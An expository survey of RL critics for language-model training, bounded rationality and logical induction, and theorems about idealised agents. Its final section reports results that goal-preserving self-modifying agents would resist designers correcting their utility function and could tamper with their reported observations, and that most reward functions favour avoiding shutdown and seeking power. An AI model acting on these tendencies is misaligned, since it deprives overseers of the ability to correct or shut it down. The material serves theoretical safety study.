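Completing an answer just twice gives a better estimate than the critic in every field. Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Hista, that needs neither a critic nor extra completions. It uses the model's internal representations to find similar points in other answers to the same problem, then averages the rewards those answers received.

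Li and colleagues measured individual answers more precisely by stopping each of 64 answers at 19 points and completing it 128 to 256 times from each point. The true probability of success often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimates hardly changed, which they call "value flattening".

The critic is often wrong even about whether the chance of success rose or fell. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes an answer in which the model wrongly concludes that x = 0 is the only solution to an equation. At this step the chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Over many answers, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, about as often as a coin toss would.

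*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that a critic's estimate does not fall at the step where a mistake occurs, even if the mistake later leads to a contradiction. The estimate may still be right, because a mistake hardly lowers the value if the model usually notices and corrects it. The 2026 measurements are stronger evidence of error because they use sampled completions, which include such corrections.

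### Why the estimates are so flat

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to training the critic on the same target, the final reward, at every token of an answer. Suppose the true value is 0.9 for the first half of an answer and 0.1 for the second half, and the answer turns out to be wrong, so the reward is 0. Predicting the true values gives an average squared error of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while a flat estimate of 0.5 gives 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the true values within the answer, so for any single answer, the training loss penalises variation.

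Averaged over enough answers that share the same beginning, the loss would still be lowest for the true values. But a long text almost never occurs twice in training, so the critic has to generalise from single outcomes. Neighbouring points in an answer also share nearly all their text, so training on every token repeats almost the same update thousands of times.

This suggests training the critic at only a few points in each answer. Li and colleagues chose the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus one near the end of very long answers. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the critic's squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The language models also improved, as the table shows with their average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

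| Training method | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic trained at every token | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, no critic | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| PPO, critic trained at a few points | 45.6% | 50.5% |

The positions matter. With three points at random positions, the smaller model reached only 36.6%, slightly less than with ordinary PPO.

Wang and colleagues instead changed the form of the critic's output. Their critic adds up one change per token and converts the sum into a probability. With the language model held fixed, it predicted the direction of changes correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same training loss. Average mathematics scores rose by 7.0 points for one model and 8.4 for another. These gains are large for a critic that still gets the direction wrong almost half the time, so better tracking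 may not be the only reason scores rose.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary critic lacks the computing power to estimate values accurately. It produces each estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and some value functions, like the one in Feng and Zhong's circuit world, probably require more sequential steps than that. A larger network of the same kind would not remove this limit. They tested this by training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed language model, ten times for each size. The larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and results for the same size varied sharply between runs.

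Their alternative is a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the language model's size and recent success rate, because the value of an unfinished answer depends on which model will finish it. Even GPT-5 estimated values poorly without enough information about that model. Generative critics became more accurate with size and varied less between runs, and the language models trained with them eventually outperformed those trained with ordinary critics or no critic.

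The scaling experiment does not show which explanation matters more. Shan and colleagues trained their ordinary critics on the final reward at every token, which Li and colleagues blame for flattening, and that may be why the larger critics failed to improve. The theory is also about worst cases, and nobody has shown that the values of typical mathematics answers are that hard to compute. However, Li and colleagues also found flattening in a simple maze game, where it got worse as the maze grew and the training stayed the same. Better targets clearly help an ordinary critic, but they may not be enough for harder problems.

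### Critics with extra information

During training, developers often have information that the model lacks, such as the correct answer. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) give this information only to the critic. Judging a half-filled Sudoku, for example, normally requires solving much of the puzzle, but a critic that has the solution can simply compare the grid with it.

The extra information does not bias the policy update as long as it does not depend on the token the model is about to choose. A reference solution meets this condition, and so do other answers to the same problem and their rewards. The outcome of the current answer does not, because it depends on that token. A critic given that outcome could predict the reward exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

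Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on two versions of a set of reasoning puzzles, a task that involved predicting what programs do, and Sudoku. Critics with extra information led to the highest rewards in all four settings, with the largest gain in Sudoku. On the program task, the critic received only the other answers and their rewards, so the method can work without a reference solution. Ordinary critics did worse than the group average in Sudoku and slightly worse on the program task. Each setting had only two or three runs, and the comparison with the group average doesn't account for the compute needed to train a critic.

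They also tried mixing the two baselines, starting with the group average and giving the critic more weight as its predictions improved. The mixture did better than an ordinary critic in all four settings of a second experiment, but in Sudoku it still did worse than the group average alone.

Another test used a λ of 0.999888 instead of 1, which still gives the outcome about 40% of the weight at the first of 8,192 tokens. Rewards rose noticeably, both with ordinary critics and with critics that had extra information. Bootstrapping can thus be worth a little bias if it removes enough noise.

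### When a critic is worth its cost

Several other groups have found that critics fail because of correctable mistakes in training. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) report that when developers discard answers that reach the length limit, the model learns to do well on the answers it finishes, but more and more of its answers run out of space. To prevent this, they keep the unfinished answers in the critic's training data. They also reduce the influence of problems with very noisy outcomes. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several such corrections, including one that keeps the critic's estimates within the range of possible rewards. Using only one answer per problem, the method matched or outperformed group-based training, although the comparison leaves out the critic's computation.

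Wei and colleagues explain why such comparisons can come out either way. They ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the number of answers per update, the amount of bootstrapping and the length of the task. They measure an update by how closely its direction matches the ideal one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For an update based on B answers, the expected match is approximately

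c/√(1 + ν/B)

Here ν measures the noise, and c is the match that would remain with unlimited data. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic reduces both. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and the group average gives c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 answers per update, the critic's match is 0.50 and the group's is 0.25. The two matches are equal at 1,500 answers. At 10,000, the group's match is 0.95, while the critic's cannot exceed 0.8 with any number of answers.

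The experiments followed this pattern. In mathematics, PPO with heavy bootstrapping was ahead in small batches, but GRPO overtook it at 1,024 answers per update. GRPO drew level with lightly bootstrapped PPO at 256 answers but did not overtake it. For agents doing long command-line tasks, PPO kept its lead until 2,048 answers per update, the largest number tested, though this result comes from a single training run per setting. In a simulation of a running robot, GRPO was ahead from 16 runs per update when each run lasted 5 steps. When each run lasted 200 steps, PPO with less bootstrapping was still ahead at 65,536 runs per update.

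These critics also had extra information, so ordinary ones might do less well. When GRPO reaches the same accuracy, it needs less computation because it has no second network to train. Critics are therefore most useful when each answer takes a lot of computation to generate, as it does for agents on long tasks. Sampling completions at every step would give more accurate values, but it is too slow for such agents. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 6 seconds per step in a game. For the playouts, they replaced the model with a player that moves at random, which is fast enough but estimates the value of random play instead of the model's own.

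## How a limited agent should decide what to compute

Searching deeper, running more playouts or training a larger critic can improve an agent's value estimates, but they take time that the agent could use to act. A limited agent therefore has to decide which calculations to make as well as which action to take. The most natural way to decide is to weigh the benefit of a calculation against the time it takes. But weighing the benefit is itself a calculation, and standard probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about the result of a calculation it could make.

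### What a calculation is worth

Suppose an agent can choose between an option worth 5 for certain and an option worth either 2 or 6, with equal chance. A calculation would reveal which value the second option has. Without the calculation, the second option is worth 4 on average, so the agent takes the 5. If the agent calculates first, half the time it finds a 6 and takes it, and otherwise it takes the 5. Its average result rises from 5 to 5.5, so the calculation is worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.5.

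Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea of the value of computation around 1990. It is the improvement the agent expects from a calculation, minus what the agent loses by spending time on it. A calculation can improve the result only if it might change the agent's choice. Suppose one option is worth 5 and the other is worth either 2 or 4.9. The agent would choose the first option whichever value it found for the second, so the calculation couldn't improve the result.

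The same is true of calculations that are too unreliable. If a quick method gives the right answer three times out of four, an option that it rates at 6 is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 on average, no more than the sure option, so the method is worthless here. A method that is right 90% of the time raises that average to 5.6, which is 0.6 more than the sure option. The agent gets a rating of 6 only half the time, so this method is worth 0.3 overall.

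Judging calculations one at a time can also go wrong. Let the second option now be the sum of two parts, each worth 0 or 3 with equal chance. A separate calculation reveals each part, and each calculation reduces the agent's result by 0.1. If one part turns out to be worth 3, the option is still worth only 4.5 on average. Neither calculation alone can therefore change the agent's choice, so an agent that considers only the next calculation would never start. Together, the calculations have a one-in-four chance of revealing a total of 6, which raises the average result from 5 to 5.25 before the reductions. The agent should make the first calculation, and then make the second only if the first part is worth 3. On average, this gains 0.25 from the better choice and loses 0.15 to the calculations.

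### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a rule, satisficing, that requires no such comparison. A satisficing agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's 1955 aim of replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have.

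The result depends on the level. Suppose the number of options is unlimited, each is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 10, and examining one subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total.

| Aspiration level | Options examined, on average | Value of the chosen option, on average | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 9.75 | 5.75 |

The best level at which to stop looking is 8. An agent that already has an 8 would find something better one time in five, and the improvement would average 1, so the expected gain from another look exactly equals the 0.2 deducted for looking.

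To work this out, the agent must know how the values are distributed. If it does, satisficing at the right level is the optimal policy for this problem. Otherwise, satisficing guarantees only that whatever the agent accepts is good enough by its own standard, and if that standard is too high, the agent may search forever. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian) notes that researchers have calculated optimal aspiration levels for certain problems, but that Simon's work did not lead to a general account of how to design a bounded agent.

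### Type II rationality and the regress

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary expected-utility maximisation, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian interpret type II rationality as finding, for each decision, the best combination of calculations and action. A chess program of this kind would examine the positions that lead it to the best move it can find in the time available. A program that searched until it found the perfect move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

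But finding the best positions to examine can be harder than finding a good move. In the first example, suppose we subtract 0.3 for making the calculation, which leaves a net gain of 0.2. If we subtract another 0.25 for working out that the calculation is worthwhile, the agent ends up with 5.5 − 0.55 = 4.95, which is less than the 5 it could have taken at once. It should have skipped the second calculation, but working that out would have required a third, and an agent that had to justify every calculation with another could never start.

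One reply is that a rational agent does not have to justify its choices by calculation. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality*, from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, points out that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose, but not how to arrive at them. Habits and plans often lead to the best act with almost no computation. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop can keep walking without reconsidering at every step. This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't help the agent find good habits. An agent that always takes the sure 5 out of habit avoids the regress but misses a gain of 0.2 every time.

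Programmers usually stop the regress with a rule for choosing calculations that itself takes little computation. Chess programs, for example, have rules that limit how far they look ahead. Russell and Wefald did part of the reasoning about calculations in advance, so that their program could quickly estimate how a given calculation would affect its choice. If making such an estimate loses the agent 0.01 and the estimate is usually right, the agent keeps most of the 0.2. But Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think that these rules are optimal, and the option with two parts shows how a sensible rule can fail.

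The economist Barton Lipman modeled the regress formally in 1991. His agent may be unsure how to choose, how to choose a way of choosing, and so on without end. Lipman gave conditions under which this series has a fixed point, where another level of deliberation would not change the choice. Under those conditions, the idea of deciding well at every level is at least consistent. But a limited agent cannot work through infinitely many levels, so the fixed point does not give it a way to choose.

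### Choosing a program instead of an act

Russell and Subramanian's own answer is to evaluate whole programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better, on average, in the environments it will face. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on machine M

Here V is the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in the set of environments E. A program's thinking time lowers its score through its effects, as when a chess program loses on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. Because that number is finite, there must always be at least one program that meets this standard by having the highest expected score, whereas usually no program can choose the perfect act in time.

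In the first example, a designer can compare a program that always takes the sure option, which earns 5, with one that always calculates first, which earns 5.2 after subtracting 0.3 for the calculation. The designer installs the second, so the agent never has to consider whether to calculate. The comparison may take a lot of computation, but the designer makes it only once. If we deduct 100 for the comparison and the agent faces the same kind of decision 1,000 times, the second program earns 200 more than the first, for a net gain of 100.

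The best program also depends on how much time the agent has. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent with three procedures, which produce answers of quality 0.2 in two seconds, 0.5 in five seconds and 0.7 in seven seconds. If the deadline is at six seconds, the agent should run the second. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the third procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.21, while the second's is 0.25. Running the first and then the second also has an expected quality of 0.25.

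In other cases a sequence is strictly better, because the agent has a rough answer ready if it is interrupted early. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads addresses on letters arriving at irregular intervals. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware.

A designer who doesn't know the deadline can use a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. Whenever the deadline comes, the last procedure the agent completed was designed for more than a quarter of the time elapsed. On a machine four times as fast, this program therefore does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadline. If there is no deadline but the result is worth less the longer it takes, the program also needs a rule for when to stop,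 so Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level.

They also allow for errors in the designer's knowledge. If each procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimates of the procedures' quality are off by at most ε′, the resulting program loses at most ε + 2ε′. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the greedy-policy bound. The designer may overrate the program they choose and underrate the best one.

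These results are for very simple agents, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. Nobody can search through all the programs that fit into 8 megabytes. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that the approach moves the problem from the agent to its designer, who is also bounded. This is true, but it still helps when the designer has more time than the agent or when the same design work can serve many decisions. It does not help an agent that faces, only once, an unfamiliar problem that no designer foresaw.

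### Why standard probability requires knowing every consequence

The calculation in the first example is worth 0.5 only because the agent gives each result a probability of one half. This is inconsistent with standard probability theory, in which B must be at least as probable as A if A implies B. Suppose the calculation would give 6. This result follows from the rules of arithmetic and the description of the option, so an agent that is certain of both must be certain of the result before it calculates anything. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that an agent is certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of.

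The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* illustrates how unrealistic this is with an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts, so by the rules everyone should be confident of it. An agent that obeyed the rules would also know which option is best without calculating, so it would gain nothing from the time and effort that calculating takes.

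The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in 1967. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) opens with his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would "entail paradox", but could not prove it.

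Good suggested keeping the standard rules and changing the question. The agent imagines an accomplice who knows the digit, and asks what the accomplice knows. An ordinary probability can describe uncertainty about what the accomplice knows, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is no longer uncertainty about the digit itself. Hacking instead relaxed the rules, so that they apply to a logical connection only once the agent knows of it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, point out that this doesn't settle which probabilities the agent should use before it knows of the connection.

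### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities for mathematical sentences as prices in an imaginary market. Each sentence has a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A slow process, such as a computer searching for proofs, publishes more theorems each day, and traders buy and sell at the day's prices.

The traditional argument for the rules of probability uses the same kind of bets. If an agent breaks the rules, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which it is certain to lose. This standard is too strict for a limited agent. If the agent sells a bet on "82,717 = 181 × 457" for 0.5, anyone who has done the multiplication can buy it for a sure profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only traders whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, and they allow these traders to make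 some profit. A market is called a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 0.5 on each. Its gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must raise the price towards 1.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either. If their shares cost 0.2 and 0.3, a trader can buy both for 0.5 and hold a pair worth at least 1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid only for proved sentences, its prices would give the probability that a sentence is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment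 of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far, so unprovable sentences can have probabilities above zero.

The algorithm that sets the prices combines more and more traders into one large trader, with limits on how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" is true at any price below 0.5, so traders would buy it, and false at any other price, so they would sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so there is always a price at which buying and selling balance.

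They prove that every logical inductor has the following properties, among others:

- The price of every sentence settles down, and the final prices obey all the rules of probability.
- If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, one for each day, the price of each day's theorem on that day approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The market learns to expect this for each new input, long before anyone could finish running the program.
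- If the truth of the sentences in a list looks random to every method that the market's traders could use, their prices approach the share that are true. The price of "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1 for remote digits, provided they really are that hard to predict.

The last property gives the agent the probability it needed in the first example. Suppose the agent faces a long series of such options, half of which are worth 6, and has no quick way to tell which ones. The probability it assigns to an option being worth 6 then approaches one half.

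All these guarantees hold only in the limit. On any particular day, the price of a particular sentence may be badly wrong, and no program can compute how long to wait for it to become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any precision, a day after which the sentence's price must stay that close to 1 if the sentence is provable. One could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a precision and a later day on which the price is further from 1 than that precision allows. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to a limit below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are provable. As with limit-computable versions of AIXI, the estimates converge without any signal that they are close.

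Logical induction also leaves open how an agent should decide what to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about". It spreads its effort over all sentences and cannot concentrate on those that matter for a decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

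Oesterheld and colleagues report that using the market's probabilities to maximise expected utility fails, because the agent has to judge what would happen if it took actions it will not take. If the market is certain that the agent will choose the first option, its guarantees provide little information about what the second would bring.

### Learning which methods keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are simple programs that each recommend an option and promise a certain reward. To count as a boundedly rational inductive agent, it must meet two conditions:

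- Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises, in total.

Suppose that in every round an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a new, remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and predicts 0.6. Because this prediction is always correct, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and after that the agent's own estimate must be at least 0.6. Its estimates may not be too high on average, so its average reward must also be at least 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, choosing them gives an average reward of only 0.5, so it must take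 the certain reward in almost every round.

If the sure option paid 0.4, the agent would learn to bet on the digit, because the same reasoning would apply to hypotheses that recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5. In general, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's rewards look random to the agent and have a known average, the agent eventually earns at least that average per round.

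This offers a way around the regress. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 5 and an option worth 2 or 6, and has a third option of calculating first and then taking the better one, which reduces its reward by 0.3. After dividing everything by 10 to fit the scale, the third option yields 0.52 on average, compared with 0.5 for the sure one. The theorem implies that the agent's average reward rises to at least 0.52. The agent learns from experience that calculating is worthwhile, without working out the value of the calculation.

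The theory also covers some cases in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. In one, option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew all logical consequences would know its own choice. If it knew that it would choose A, B would be worth 1, so it would choose B. If it knew that it would choose B, B would be worth 0, so it would choose A. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because it always receives 0.5 when it follows a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a payoff of 0.5.

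Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, hypotheses bid for control of the decision by promising a reward, and none can bid more than it owns. The winner pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which lets it bid again after losing its money. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses on its list, and they prove that this is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

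These guarantees also hold only in the limit, and approaching it can take extremely many rounds. One of the allowance rules that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis always takes a sure 0.5, and the hundredth can earn 0.9. The hundredth cannot outbid the first until it has saved more than 0.5, which takes about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds. Replacing n with √n in the rule reduces this to about 6.3 million rounds, but larger allowances let bad hypotheses promise more reward that they don't deliver. After 1,000 rounds, the upper bound on the agent's average overestimate is 0.10, compared with 0.012 under the first rule.

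The agent also considers only the reward for the current decision. In a sequence of decisions like harvest-or-invest, it would learn to harvest, since investing brings no reward until the next step. For the same reason, it would undervalue a calculation that is useful mainly for later choices.

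## What theorems about optimal agents do and do not say about real ones

Researchers often prove theorems about agents that compute their value functions exactly, hoping the results also apply to agents that approximate them. Two well-known examples are that a rational agent would not corrupt its own goals, and that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Whether these conclusions hold for a real agent depends on which errors it makes, since some barely affect the conclusion and others reverse it.

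### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program could replace its goal with an easier one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program whose text interface has a bug. The program can type a command that changes its utility function to give every situation the highest possible score, 1.

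In their model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will follow from the next step on, so the agent can switch to any policy at any time. Whether it chooses to depends on how it calculates value. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the chess program earns an average of 0.5 per step while it tries to win, but only 0.1 once it no longer cares about winning. The table shows the value it assigns to each option.

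| How the agent judges the future | Keep the utility function | Change it |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have later | 5 | 10 |
| By its present one, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| By its present one, foreseeing how it will act | 5 | 1.4 |

An agent that judges outcomes by its later utility function makes the change. An agent that ignores how the change would affect its later choices is indifferent to it, so it might damage itself by accident. Only an agent that foresees this effect and judges it by its current utility function has a reason to refuse.

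Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so a policy that would choose badly after some observation has a lower expected value than the present one. An exact agent therefore never adopts it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

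Under the theorem, the agent preserves whatever goal it starts with, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports the results of its games, because tampering changes what the program observes without changing its utility function.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

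Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They find that the loss stays bounded if the agent's knowledge is slightly wrong but it chooses perfectly given that knowledge. Such an agent never adopts a policy that it considers worse. It may repeat the same mistake forever, but the ability to modify itself does not add to the loss.

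A bounded loss can still be large. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 10. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.7.

A wrong discount factor can do much more harm. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It can receive either 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. The agent values these at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the early rewards, but their correct values are 6.8 and 93.2.

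The loss can grow exponentially if the agent's choices are imperfect. Suppose the agent's initial choice, including the policies it will adopt later, has a value within ε of the best possible. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, because the agent discounts it. The later loss, measured from step t, can therefore be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent could work perfectly for 44 steps, then adopt a policy that always takes the worst action. Seen from the start, this reduces its value by just 0.097. Seen from step 45, it loses everything.

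Making the agent more accurate only postpones the collapse, and no positive ε rules it out. At γ = 0.9, dividing ε by ten delays it by about 22 steps. If ε is exactly zero, the result of Everitt and colleagues holds again, except on events with probability zero.

A fixed policy that is near-optimal only at the start can also fail in this way, because it can count steps and change its behaviour at the 45th. But if a fixed policy is within ε of optimal after every possible history, its loss never exceeds ε. An agent that can modify itself loses this guarantee, because it can replace itself with a successor that does not meet this condition.

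These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. The collapse hardly matters under the agent's own discounting, but it does matter to designers who care about the distant future and chose a discount factor below 1 only to make the computation easier.

### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies whether optimal agents would try to gain power and avoid shutdown whatever their goals. It defines the power of a state, roughly, as the optimal value an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. A state usually has more power if the agent can reach more outcomes from it.

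The argument is easiest to follow in the video game Pac-Man. Suppose that if the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. An agent can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome is a fruit. If death is best, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes survival best.

The general theorem applies when relabelling the states turns one set of options into part of a larger set. For agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions. This requires an environment that represents shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave and has at least two other states where the agent could stay forever.

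The proof assumes that the environment is finite, the agent can see its state, and its policy is exactly optimal. "Most" here means most of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, with each way weighted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose reward functions at random, but add that it may be hard to find one that avoids the problem.

Even an optimal agent does not always go where it would have the most power. In one example, rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of the reward functions drawn this way.

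The ranking of states by power can reverse for a bounded agent. Turner and colleagues compare two states in an environment with a huge number of actions. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With the same random rewards, an exact agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, because the best of two rewards averages 2/3 and the best of three averages 3/4. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. It therefore knows of only one outcome on the right, so its power there is 1/2, compared with 2/3 on the left.

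### Decision rules that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to keep options open does not require optimal choices. The decision rule only needs to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If each setting that favours the smaller set can be turned into n different settings that favour the larger one, with no overlap, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set.

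The table shows the chance of survival in the Pac-Man example under several rules, for each utility that death might have. The fruits get the other two utilities.

| Decision rule | Death is worth 0 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Usually choose better outcomes (Boltzmann rule) | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
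| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the rule that always chooses death fails to be retargetable. All the others, including the rule that picks the worst outcome, have an average chance of survival of 2/3. If a rule looks only at utilities, and every assignment of utilities counts equally, it must choose each of the three outcomes a third of the time on average, and two of them require survival. The tendency to survive therefore comes from how many outcomes require survival, and is not evidence of how intelligently the agent chooses.

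An agent's behavior can depend heavily on whether it chooses between actions or between final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four of them lead to death and only climbing down a ladder is safe. If the agent's settings attach rewards to actions, most settings make it choose one of the four and die. If they attach rewards to final outcomes, most make it climb down, because it can reach many more outcomes by staying alive.

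An agent must also be able to reach the outcomes. DQN, the Q-learning program for Atari games, explores too little to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the reward functions that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so changing the reward does not redirect it to other rooms and the theorem does not apply. A learner that can explore three more rooms can find a sword in them. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be easier to redirect by changing the reward, and thus more likely to produce agents that seek power.

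### Is optimal behaviour the right thing to study?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the focus on optimal policies in an exchange with Turner. He argued that in any environment like the real world, the optimal policy is impossibly complex and would take infinite computation to find. He compared an optimal table of actions to a cheat sheet, because it lists the answers that a skilled agent has to work out. Even if the two look alike in tiny problems, he said, neither is a simplified model of the other. Ngo thought that studying near-optimal behaviour would be hardly more useful, for much the same reasons. He added that useful predictions about agents that fall short of the optimal policy don't require knowing that policy. For example, he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take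 over the world.

Turner replied that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse and a sensible place to start. A theorem about optimal behaviour can also support predictions about agents that are capable but not optimal. We can safely predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will not let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even though we cannot predict how he will open the game. Similarly, if most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, a capable agent should be able to notice this even if it has not found the optimal policy.

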